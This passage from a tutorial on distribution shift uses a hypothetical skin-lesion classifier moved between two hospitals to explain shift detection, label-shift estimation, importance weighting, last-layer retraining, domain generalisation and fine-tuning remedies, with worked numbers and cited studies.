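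A scanner's mark on an X-ray can also mislead a model. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists other misleading features that researchers have found, including image textures, backgrounds, rare words in text and clinical habits in medical data.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation of the effect. The true class depended on an object's shape, but the object's colour matched the class with probability p in training and only 1 − p in the shifted test. As p rose from 0.5 to 0.98, a model trained in the usual way reached nearly 99% accuracy on the training data, while its accuracy on the shifted data fell to 14%. A model that used only shape stayed near 85% on both. Comparing the two models only on data from the training source would have favoured the one that failed on the shifted data.

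*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) strengthened the link between colour and vehicle type in its images from 0.75 to 0.9. Accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2% in the biased experiment, but the detection score for trucks on an unbiased test set fell by 21%.

Hospital A can look for some of these shortcuts without any data from hospital B. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) removes the image to test reward models that score answers about images. A model that still performs well must be judging the text alone. Hospital A could similarly cover only the lesion in each photograph. If the model still does much better than always guessing the most common diagnosis, it is using the background. This check misses shortcuts on the lesion itself, such as the colour of the light.

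### Telling the two sets of inputs apart

Hospital B can send photographs long before it has confirmed diagnoses for them. One way to compare them with hospital A's is to train a domain classifier, a second model that predicts which hospital a photograph came from. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, use it as follows:

1. Take photographs from both hospitals, in equal numbers, and split each set in half.
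2. Train the domain classifier on the first halves, with the hospital as the label.
3. Measure its accuracy on the second halves. If the two sets do not differ, it will be right about half the time.
4. Calculate how likely it is that guessing would do as well.
5. Look at the photographs that it most confidently assigns to hospital B, which often show what has changed.

If the second halves contain 400 photographs and the classifier classifies 230 of them correctly, the chance of doing at least that well by guessing is below 1 in 500. Hospital A can conclude that the photographs differ, even though the classifier is right only 57.5% of the time.

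Another test uses the diagnostic model that the hospital already has. An engineer runs it on both sets and, for each diagnosis, compares how the model's probabilities are distributed at the two hospitals. With ten diagnoses there are ten comparisons, so the engineer reports a shift only if one of them has a p-value below 0.005, a tenth of the usual 0.05. Rabanser and colleagues planted many kinds of shift in handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, such as noise, rotation and a shortage of one class. This is how often each test noticed:

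| Inputs from use | Domain classifier | Model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 19% |
| 100 | 21% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 79% |

These averages include very slight shifts. With 100 inputs, the test on the model's probabilities detected 82% of the large shifts and 14% of the small ones. A shortage of one class was especially hard to detect. The test found it in 7% of cases with 200 inputs and in 70% with 10,000.

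A detectable shift may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on objects photographed from one side and tested it on the same objects photographed from the other. Their detection tests found a clear shift, but the model's accuracy did not drop. They even found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

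They suggest testing whether a shift is harmful by having an expert label the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new source, then measuring the model's accuracy on them. This took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were inputs. But these are the most unusual inputs, so the model's accuracy on them is probably lower than its accuracy on all of hospital B's inputs.

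### Estimating class frequencies from predictions

If hospital B sees more melanomas than hospital A, the model's predictions can show roughly how many more, without any new diagnoses. The method corrects the share of positive predictions for the model's known error rates. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes it and proves that it works under certain conditions.

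Suppose that on hospital A's held-out photographs the model flags 90% of melanomas and, by mistake, 20% of other lesions. At hospital B it flags 34% of all photographs. If q is the true share of melanomas there, then:

0.9 q + 0.2 (1 − q) = 0.34

This gives 0.7 q = 0.14, so q = 0.20. A fifth of hospital B's photographs show melanomas, although the model flags a third of all its photographs. With ten diagnoses there are ten such equations, which a computer solves together. In matrix form they are μ = C w, where μ lists how often the model predicts each diagnosis at hospital B, and C(i, j) is the share of hospital A's photographs that the model calls i and that are truly j. The solution w gives each diagnosis's frequency at hospital B divided by its frequency at hospital A.

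The model can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as it tells the classes apart to some degree, but a poor model makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 photographs from hospital B, the standard error of the 34% is about 1.5 percentage points. Dividing by 0.7, the difference between 0.9 and 0.2, gives a standard error of about 2 points for q. If the model flagged 50% of melanomas and 40% of other lesions, the divisor would be 0.1 and the standard error about 15 points.

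The method also requires that every diagnosis at hospital B appears in hospital A's data, and that each diagnosis looks the same at both hospitals. Yellow light can break the second condition. Suppose it makes the model flag 30% of harmless lesions at hospital B, where only 10% of the photographs show melanomas. The model then flags 36% of all photographs, and the calculation gives a plausible but wrong melanoma share of 23%. Only an impossible result is a warning, such as the negative share the calculation gives if the model flags 15% of photographs at hospital B.

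*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares this approach with an older one based on maximum likelihood. The older method starts with a guess at the new class frequencies, adjusts the model's probabilities to fit the guess, averages them to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess barely changes. It uses more of the information in each prediction, but overconfident probabilities can distort its estimate.

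### Splitting the loss of accuracy

Once hospital B has some confirmed diagnoses, it can measure how much accuracy the model has lost and investigate why. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a method for splitting the drop into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a change in how labels relate to inputs (concept shift).

Labelling can be compared only on kinds of photograph that both hospitals have. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared mix of inputs, in which an input's share is proportional to pq/(p + q), where p and q are its frequencies in training and in use. An input that is missing from either side gets a share of zero. Here is an invented example with three kinds of photograph:

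| Photographs | Share at A | Share at B | Shared mix | Error at A | Error at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lesions | 75% | 25% | 60% | 4% | 4% |
| Borderline lesions | 25% | 25% | 40% | 24% | 44% |
| Yellow-light phone pictures | 0% | 50% | 0% | | 36% |

The model's error is 9% at hospital A and 30% at hospital B. On the shared mix, it is 12% with hospital A's labels and 20% with hospital B's. The loss of 21 points therefore has three parts:

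- 3 points (9% to 12%) because hard but familiar lesions make up more of the shared mix than of hospital A's photographs.
- 8 points (12% to 20%) because hospital B's pathologists label borderline lesions differently.
- 10 points (20% to 30%) because of inputs that are rare or missing in the training data.

Real photographs don't fall into three groups, so the method weights each one using a domain classifier. When both hospitals supply the same number of photographs, the weight of a photograph from hospital A is the classifier's probability that it came from hospital B, and the weight of one from hospital B is the probability that it came from hospital A. Photographs that the classifier can't place count most overall. The weighted average errors of the two sets estimate the two middle numbers, 12% and 20%.

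Cai and colleagues tested this on models that predict from US census data whether a person has a job. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points and the change that helped:

| Training data → use | Harder familiar inputs | Changed labelling | New inputs | Change that helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia → Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Adding education as an input: 61% → 70% |
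| Only people up to 25 → all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Adding data on all ages: 66% → 73% |
| Too many people up to 25 → all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweighting the training data: 69% → 80% |

Education was deliberately left out of the data for the first row. People in Maryland have more education on average, and education affects employment, so people with identical inputs to the model had different chances of having a job in the two states. "Changed labelling" can therefore mean that the model lacks information, so it can appear even if hospital B's pathologists did nothing differently. Wrong labels at hospital B would also be counted in the "changed labelling" column.

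The distinction between the first and last kinds of loss is less clear. The data in the third row already included people of all ages and reweighting was enough, yet most of the loss is listed under new inputs. Cai and colleagues call the distinction somewhat arbitrary. The method also fails if the two sets of inputs don't overlap. Differences of less than a point or so are within its margin of error.

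### What only fresh labels can show

Suppose hospital B's photographs look exactly like hospital A's, but its pathologists call many borderline lesions melanoma that hospital A calls atypical moles. A domain classifier would do no better than chance, and the estimated class frequencies would match hospital A's. The model's accuracy would fall, but no test could detect the change without new diagnoses from hospital B.

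Unlabelled tests are a poor guide to a model's performance even when the inputs do change. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), engineers rely on measures of input drift because labels arrive late, although these measures correlate only weakly with actual performance loss. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) similarly criticizes the usual shift detectors for ignoring how much a shift affects performance. A drift alarm is a good reason to collect labels, but they can be needed even when there is no alarm.

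Measuring the drop in accuracy at hospital B requires a random sample of its patients, not only those whose lesions a surgeon removed. A few hundred diagnoses are enough to detect a large drop. If the model is right on 90% of 400 photographs at hospital A and 84% of 400 at hospital B, the difference of 6 points has a margin of error of about 4.6 points, so the drop is probably real. Detecting a drop of 3 points would require several times as many diagnoses.

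Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. A hospital that tests its model every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats monitoring as a single test that continues as data arrive, and limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period. The alarm signals an excessive loss of performance, rather than any change in the inputs. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends that hospitals test separately for changed data and worse performance, and decide in advance how large a loss of performance they will accept.

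### Accuracy on the line

A hospital often has several models to choose from and few labels from the new site. Miller and colleagues found a pattern that helps with this choice. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large networks, and measured each one's accuracy on data from its training source and on shifted data. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, the models fell almost exactly on a line for many shifts, with lower accuracy on the shifted data.

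The line is straightest after a transformation called the probit, Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy in use) = a + b Φ⁻¹(accuracy at the source)

Suppose one model scores 80% at hospital A and 60% at hospital B, and another scores 90% and 70%. If the accuracies are plotted on a probit scale, the line through these two points predicts that a third model with 95% at hospital A will reach about 77% at hospital B. A real fit would need many more models. For 219 models tested on ImageNet and on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of its test set, a fitted line explained 99.6% of the variation. For 162 models tested on satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%.

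Larger training sets, longer training and different settings moved models along the line but not off it. In these cases, the model that does best at hospital A will also do best at hospital B, and ordinary improvements carry over. Hospital B can't use the line to predict how large its loss will be until a few models have been tested on its own labelled data.

Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In their mathematical model, the two classes are round clouds of points, and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction and changes their spread. No classifier is trained with information about that direction, so all linear classifiers lose accuracy by nearly the same rule.

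The pattern fails for some shifts. In Camelyon17-WILDS, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer that has spread, the test images come from a hospital missing from the training data, with different staining and imaging. Models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The pattern also broke when random noise was added to CIFAR-10 pictures. The line then explained only 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures. Wrong labels in the training data can reverse the relationship.

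### Changed labelling in tables

The line is much less reliable for data in tables. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tested 22 methods, each with 200 settings, on census and traffic data. They used Cai and colleagues' method to work out how much of each loss came from changed labelling:

| Task and shift | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share from changed labelling | Variation explained by the line |
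|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 19% |
| Mobility, Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 37% |
| Taxi trips, New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 51% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Traffic accidents, California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 4% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 75% |
| Income, younger → older people | 11.2 | 0% | 84% |

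The line fits well in the two rows where changed inputs caused most of the loss and badly in the other five. A larger share of changed labelling does not always mean a worse fit, since the taxi data have the highest share and the best fit of those five. The last row is an artificial shift, which the researchers made by changing the mix of ages.

Changed labelling was also the most common problem, causing most of the loss in at least 80% of the 169 pairs of places or years where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. It is still the most common shift in the latest version of the work, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023, revised 2025), which covers eight data sets and 90,000 model configurations. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* reports the same for 7,650 pairs from three census data sets, while changed inputs dominate in images.

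This is probably because a photograph usually contains most of what an expert needs to name the object, whereas a row in a table leaves out much of what determines a person's income. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) note in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* that a single classifier can do well in every setting of the standard image benchmarks. A single classifier can't do this for judgments such as whether a sentence is offensive, because different groups of people give different answers.

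Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, seem to contradict this. They compared 19 types of model on 15 tasks and found a linear trend between accuracy on the source data and accuracy on the shifted data, with a correlation of 0.81. Source accuracy and the change in class frequencies together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on the shifted data. But they pooled all 15 tasks, and some tasks are much easier than others, which alone can produce a trend even if the models within each task are scattered. Liu and colleagues looked at one shift at a time, which is closer to what a hospital faces when choosing a model.

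Gardner and colleagues' result suggests that a change in class frequencies is a useful warning sign. The drop in performance also varied widely across their tasks. A model that predicts whether pupils will answer the next question correctly lost 34 points at new schools, one that predicts deaths in intensive care lost 6 points on patients with a different type of insurance, and one that predicts income lost about 1 point in a new region.

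### Synthetic and natural tests

Researchers who have no data from a second hospital can use benchmarks. ImageNet-C, from 2019, applies 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise and blur, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. The labels stay correct and the researcher controls the severity, so the cause of any drop in accuracy is clear. ImageNet-V2, from the same year, has 10,000 new photographs collected by nearly the same procedure as the originals. WILDS, from 2021, gathers ten data sets with shifts that occur in practice, including 470,386 satellite images from different years and regions and 323,847 pictures of animals from cameras in different places.

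Tests on artificially damaged images are a doubtful guide to natural shifts because the results depend heavily on the kind of damage. On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues found a nearly perfect linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original images and on images with artificial fog, but a poor linear fit for random noise. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that models rank differently on ImageNet-C depending on the kind of damage. Its own test applies more realistic changes, such as snow or a cartoon style, in gradually increasing strength and records the point at which each model fails.

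Results also differ from one natural shift to another. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) compares an ordinary image network with one whose design accounts for quarter-turn rotations. The rotation-aware network was 15.3 points more accurate when the models moved from one collection of pet photographs to another, after the researchers had removed 501 pictures that appeared in both. On tissue images from other hospitals, it led by 2.3 points overall and was ahead on nine of ten slides, by up to 8.8 points. But from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, the ordinary network led by 4.5 points. Rotation makes little difference to what a tissue image shows, which may explain the rotation-aware network's advantage there. Hospital B would learn more from a few hundred of its own photographs than from any of these benchmarks.

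### A deployed model at a new hospital

Epic, a medical-records software company, supplies hundreds of US hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUROC for identifying patients with sepsis was 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and still raised an alert for 18% of all patients.

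A different rate of sepsis can't explain the gap by itself, because AUROC compares patients with sepsis to patients without it, regardless of how many there are of each. The Michigan patients or their records may have differed from those in Epic's data, or Epic and Michigan may have defined sepsis differently. Epic's figures may also have been too high to begin with. Working out how much each of these contributed would require Epic's development data as well as Michigan's. A hospital can find the problem without knowing its cause by running a new model on its own past records, where the outcomes are already known, before any doctor sees an alert.

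## Preparing a model for shifted data

Every remedy for distribution shift relies on something staying the same between training and use. For example, weighting hospital A's photographs to match hospital B's mix of patients helps only if pathologists at both hospitals would give the same photograph the same diagnosis. So an engineer needs a rough idea of the type of shift before choosing a remedy, and can get one from the tests and labelled samples covered earlier.

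### Importance weighting

Suppose 1,000 of hospital A's 10,000 photographs show dark skin, while half of hospital B's do. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training photograph by how much more common such photographs are at hospital B:

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

A photograph of dark skin gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and any other photograph gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. If the model is wrong on 24% of the dark-skin photographs and 4% of the others, its error at hospital A is 6%. The weighted error is 0.1 × 5 × 24% + 0.9 × 0.56 × 4% = 14%, which is also its error at hospital B. In general, P(x) cancels out of the average:

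E_P[w(x) ℓ(x, y)] = E_Q[ℓ(x, y)]

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the derivation, which assumes that photographs relate to diagnoses in the same way at both hospitals. Hospital A must also have some examples of every kind of photograph found at hospital B, because weighting cannot make up for missing photographs.

A domain classifier can estimate the weights for real photographs. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of photographs from the two hospitals and gives a photograph a probability q of coming from hospital B, the photograph's weight is q/(1 − q).

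Under label shift, the weight depends on the diagnosis instead, w(y) = Q(y)/P(y), and the hospital does not have to retrain the model. It can multiply the model's probability for each diagnosis by that diagnosis's weight, then rescale the results to add up to one. The corrected probabilities are only as reliable as the original ones, and the method works only if each disease looks the same at both hospitals.

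Large weights make training less stable, because a few photographs then dominate the loss. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². In the dark-skin example it is 3,600, so the 10,000 weighted photographs are roughly equivalent to 3,600 unweighted ones. Raising every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1 makes the weights more even. With λ = 0.5 the effective sample size rises to 8,000, but dark skin then accounts for only 25% of the total weight instead of 50%. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the choice of exponent as a trade-off between correcting the shift and limiting the variance. Kimura and Hino also describe relative weights, Q/((1 − λ)P + λQ), which cannot exceed 1/λ.

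Photographs have thousands of pixels, and most differences between two hospitals' pixels have nothing to do with the diagnosis. A different background cloth at hospital B would change the weights and add variance without improving the model. Jiao, Kang and colleagues therefore compute the weights from a learned representation that keeps the information relevant to the label (*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, 2026). Under their assumptions, the bound on the extra error shrinks with the number of examples n as n^(−β/(2β + d)), where d is the number of dimensions and β measures how smooth the functions are. With β = 2, halving the bound takes 4,096 times as much data in 20 dimensions and 16 times as much in 4. Their method had the highest average accuracy of four variants on six data sets.

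### Why the weights lose their effect

Importance weighting comes from statistics, where models are usually too simple to fit all the data. Such a model has to make mistakes somewhere, and the weights determine where. A large network can fit every training photograph, and once the loss on a photograph is zero, multiplying it by a weight of five has no effect.

Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* by training networks to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR-10, with weights of up to 256 to 1 in favour of either animal. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes over the data they had no clear relationship to the share of test pictures that the networks called dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on a test picture, about the same as the 78% among networks that differed only in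 their random starting values.

Importance weights lose their influence as a network's scores grow because of the shape of the cross-entropy loss. Once a network classifies an example correctly by a wide margin m, the loss is close to exp(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives exp(−(m − ln w)), so a weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by about 5.5. The network can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its scores, and once the margins reach 100, a difference of 5.5 hardly matters. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of the effect. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes a loss that falls more slowly, as 1/m^α. Weighting this loss is equivalent to multiplying the margin by a constant instead of subtracting one from it, so the weight keeps its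 influence however large the scores grow.

Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, restored some of the effect, presumably because it stops the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore it. Removing examples of the over-represented class did change the predictions, so they suggest it as an alternative when data is plentiful.

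In practice, many engineers stop training long before the weights lose their effect. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT, the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to lose their influence, while fine-tuning typically lasts three or four. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) shows what weights do early in training. A small network was trained on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, it separated the two common digits by step 40, the common from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With weights, it learned all of these distinctions by about step 70. Weights are therefore best combined with early stopping, and they probably help little if the model is trained to zero loss.

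### Re-balancing groups and retraining the last layer

Correcting for a misleading feature requires a different kind of balance, between groups defined by both label and feature. Hospital A has 800 melanomas with a ruler and 200 without, and 450 other lesions with a ruler and 8,550 without. Training on equal numbers from these four groups would make the ruler useless as a clue, but it would discard 92% of the photographs.

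Deep feature reweighting avoids most of that waste by balancing only the data for the last layer. For a model that separates melanoma from everything else, it works as follows:

1. Set aside a fifth of the photographs, which gives groups of 160, 40, 90 and 1,710.
2. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the rest.
3. Keep 40 photographs from each of the set-aside groups, 160 in all.
4. Freeze the network except for its last layer, give that layer new random weights, and train it on the 160.

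The method assumes that the network has learned to recognise both melanomas and rulers, and that its last layer just relies too much on the rulers. Half of the 160 photographs show melanomas, but only 10% of hospital A's patients have one, so the new layer overestimates the probability of melanoma. Dividing the predicted odds of melanoma by 9 corrects this.

*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) gives another reason to retrain only the last layer. It points out that weighting the loss has no effect on a network large enough to fit every training example, but the last layer often has no more parameters than there are retraining examples. In that case, the layer can't fit them all, so weighting the loss works again.

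In some experiments, last-layer retraining appeared to help even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, attribute this to hidden re-balancing, such as a validation set that happened to contain more of the rare groups. They varied the size of the smaller groups from 5% to 100% of the larger ones, separately for the two training stages, on two image and two text benchmarks. Retraining clearly improved accuracy on the worst group only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Worst-group accuracy after retraining was also close to that of a network trained from the start on data with the same balance.

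Balancing classes is easier than balancing groups, since nobody has to record which photographs contain rulers, but it helps only partly because rulers remain more common among melanomas. If hospital A kept 200 melanomas and 200 other lesions from the set-aside photographs, about 160 of the melanomas and 10 of the others would have a ruler. Automatic feature reweighting instead gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the first model gave the correct class. With γ = 4, a melanoma at p = 0.2 counts about 16 times as much as one at p = 0.9. Many of the melanomas at 0.2 will be those without a ruler, but others will be photographs with wrong labels, so the held-out labels need checking first.

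### Features that stay useful everywhere

All these methods require some knowledge of hospital B or of the misleading feature. Domain generalisation aims to prepare a model for a setting that nobody has data from. The usual approach is to train on several sources, say hospitals A, C and D, and look for features that predict the diagnosis at all of them. Rulers predict melanoma at hospital A but perhaps not at C, whereas an irregular border predicts it at every hospital.

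Many algorithms use this idea. DANN trains a domain classifier to predict from the representation which hospital a photograph came from, and trains the rest of the network to make that classifier fail, so that the representation no longer contains this information. CORAL makes the correlations between features match across hospitals. Invariant risk minimisation optimises for a representation on which the same last layer is the best one at every hospital.

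Hiding which hospital a photograph came from can do harm if the hospitals differ in how common each disease is. Suppose 10% of photographs at hospital A and 20% at hospital C show melanomas. If the representations have exactly the same distribution at both, the model flags the same share of photographs at each, so its error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least 10 percentage points. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, note that most of these algorithms assume class frequencies are the same in every domain. They proved that the loss in a new domain is at most the loss in the training domains plus two terms, one for changed class frequencies and one for changed appearance. The first term is larger when the model does badly on the classes whose frequency has changed.

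In 2021 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a benchmark that tunes such algorithms with equal care and tests them on several image collections. According to a passage quoted by Zhu and colleagues, plain training on the pooled data outperformed the state of the art on average, and no algorithm in DomainBed beat it by more than 1%. Much of the earlier progress had apparently come from comparisons with a badly tuned baseline. In 2025 Teterwak and colleagues tuned plain training further, and their version, ERM++, beat all the recent methods they compared it with on DomainBed. Researchers have since reported better results on the benchmark with newer methods, including the one by Yeom and colleagues.

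### When pooling is enough

In October 2025 Zhu and colleagues proposed an explanation for why plain training on pooled data is so hard to beat. Pooling is enough if one classifier is the best possible in every domain, as on the standard image benchmarks, but not if the right answer depends on the domain. Suppose hospital A's pathologists record a certain kind of borderline lesion as melanoma 20% of the time and hospital C's do so 80% of the time. If each hospital contributes the same number of these lesions, half are labelled melanoma in the pooled data, and any classifier that uses only the photograph is wrong half the time. A classifier that is also given the hospital can be wrong only 20% of the time.

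No search for invariant features can close this gap, because the missing information is not in the photograph. Zhu and colleagues instead added a description of the domain to the input, both in training and in use. They compared this with plain training on three tasks:

| Task | Description of the domain | Plain training | With the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences, as judged by different annotators | Annotator's age, region and so on | 49.1% | 90.5% |
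| Star ratings of product reviews | 20 other reviews by the same person, without ratings | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Objects in four visual styles | Name of the style | 98.6% | 98.6% |

Invariant risk minimisation, CORAL and a third algorithm scored between 48.1% and 49.1% on the first task, no better than plain training. The rise to 90.5% is surprisingly large, since two people of the same age from the same region can still disagree. The profiles may partly identify individual annotators, in which case the method would help less with new annotators. In the second task, where all the test reviewers were new, the gain was 1.2 points. The last row is for a large pre-trained image model. Smaller models gained at most 1.6 points from the description.

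These tasks used text or pictures alone. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, ran a similar test in May 2026 for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks, comparing plain training with eight specialised methods under the same tuning. The last column is for a network trained on labelled data from the new domain itself:

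| Task | Plain training | Best specialised method | MOOSA | Trained on the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, video and sound | 59.8% | 64.9% | 63.8% | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoons, video and sound | 68.9% | 71.0% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults, vibration and sound | 69.9% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

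Dong and colleagues found that no specialised method is best throughout. MBCD, the best method on kitchen actions, came last on motor faults, below plain training. They also conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal gains, but a gain of 8 points on motor faults is not marginal, and MOOSA had higher average accuracy than plain training in every combination of task and inputs when the networks trained on several domains. MOOSA trains the network on extra tasks, such as predicting part of one input from another, and keeps any one input from dominating. It may be worth trying on sensor data, whereas the case for plain training is much stronger on ordinary photographs.

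The number of training domains mattered as much as the method. Plain training on video and sound from two kitchens reached 59.8% accuracy in a third, compared with an average of 51.3% when training used only one kitchen. When models trained on a single motor condition were tested on another, accuracy fell to between 2% and 18% in the hardest cases. For hospital A, adding photographs from two more hospitals would probably help more than a new algorithm.

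### Pre-training and careful fine-tuning

Broad pre-training gives a network some of that variety in advance. Dong and colleagues also tested CLIP, which was trained on images and captions from the web, without training it further on their tasks. It recognised 91.1% of the actions by people, animals and cartoons, 20 percentage points more than the best specialised method and almost as many as a network trained on the new domain. On the kitchen actions, however, the best general model they tried reached only 39.7%. Pre-training helps most when its data covers the shift, and the web has far more cartoons than close-ups of hands working in a kitchen.

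Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found a similar result in an older and larger comparison, *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six image data sets. They created three shifts, in which an attribute was misleading, rare or missing in the training data. Pre-training on ImageNet was best on average when an attribute was rare and among the best when it was missing. But most of the gain was on pictures of simple objects in controlled scenes. Pre-training did not always help on tissue images from different hospitals and on wildlife photographs.

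Fine-tuning can undo the benefit. In *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the explanation is that some pre-trained parameters may already suit the unseen domain, and training them on the source data moves them away. A simple remedy has two steps:

1. Freeze the pre-trained network and train only a new last layer on hospital A's photographs.
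2. Unfreeze everything and continue training at a low learning rate.

The order matters because the last layer starts with random weights. A training step changes a photograph's representation by an amount proportional to Σ_k (y_k − p_k) v_k, where v_k is the list of last-layer weights for diagnosis k. At first the v_k point in random directions and the errors y_k − p_k are large, about 0.9 for the correct diagnosis if there are ten diagnoses. Training the whole network at once therefore distorts its features in arbitrary ways, mainly for the kinds of photograph in the training set, and the last layer adapts to the distorted features. That layer then no longer fits photographs from hospital B that use other features. If the last layer is trained first and gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.9, the error is only 0.1 and the v_k no longer point in random directions.

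Kumar and colleagues tested the two-step recipe in 2022 on ten data sets with shifts. On data like the training data, full fine-tuning was on average 2 percentage points more accurate than training only the last layer, but on shifted data it was 7 points less accurate. The two-step recipe beat full fine-tuning by 1 point on data like the training data and by 10 points on shifted data.

Pan and colleagues update only the small share of parameters whose gradients are large in every training domain and vary little between domains. They report better results on DomainBed than the leading methods they compared against.

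### Augmentation

Data augmentation alters the training pictures in ways that should not change the label. If hospital B takes its phone photographs under yellow light, hospital A can tint its photographs yellow. Wiles and colleagues found that augmentation works when it imitates a real difference between settings, and otherwise may waste the network's capacity. Random colour changes were essential on two of their data sets but harmful on the tissue images. Colour also helps doctors diagnose skin lesions, so strong random colour changes would be a poor choice for hospital A, but a mild yellow tint would be reasonable.

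A network can also learn to make the alterations. Wiles and colleagues used CycleGAN, which learns to change one attribute of a picture while keeping the rest the same, and found it the most consistent of the 19 methods against misleading features. At hospital A, it could add a ruler to some photographs and erase it from others. A dermatologist should check a sample of the altered photographs, because the network might also change the lesion.

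Wiles and colleagues found no way to tell in advance which method would work best on a given data set. Later comparisons narrow the choice somewhat. Hill and colleagues show that most of the benefit of last-layer retraining comes from balanced data, and Zhu and colleagues identify cases where invariant features cannot help.

### Adaptation during use

Some methods change the model after it is deployed at hospital B, using only unlabelled photographs. The simplest method updates batch normalisation, a step in many networks that subtracts a unit's average output and divides by its standard deviation. If yellow light raises a unit's output by 0.5 on every photograph, recalculating the average at hospital B removes the effect completely.

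The same calculation fails when the mix of patients has changed. Suppose a unit outputs 2 for melanomas and 0 for everything else. At hospital A, where 10% of photographs show melanomas, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so a melanoma has a normalised value of 3. At a cancer centre where half the photographs show melanomas, the average and standard deviation are both 1, so the normalised value falls to 1. The later layers were trained on melanomas with a value of 3 and may now miss some that the original network would have found. Small batches have the same problem, since one morning's patients may not be typical.

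Other methods keep training the model on its own predictions. If yellow light causes the model to misclassify moles as melanomas, each update reinforces the error. In the comparison by Wiles and colleagues, adaptive methods, including the batch-normalisation update, improved results little or not at all. A hospital that adapts its model should keep running the original alongside it and compare both on newly confirmed diagnoses.

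### Labelling data from the new setting

New labels are the only remedy here that works for every type of shift, including a change in how pathologists label borderline lesions. Networks that Dong and colleagues trained on the new domain were 6 to 22 points more accurate than the best specialised method. That gain is an upper limit, because they had far more labels than most hospitals could collect. With a few hundred labels, hospital B can retrain just the last layer, which has few enough parameters to learn from them. Its sample should include every diagnosis, and if the engineer adds extra cases of rare ones, the class weights can correct for that.

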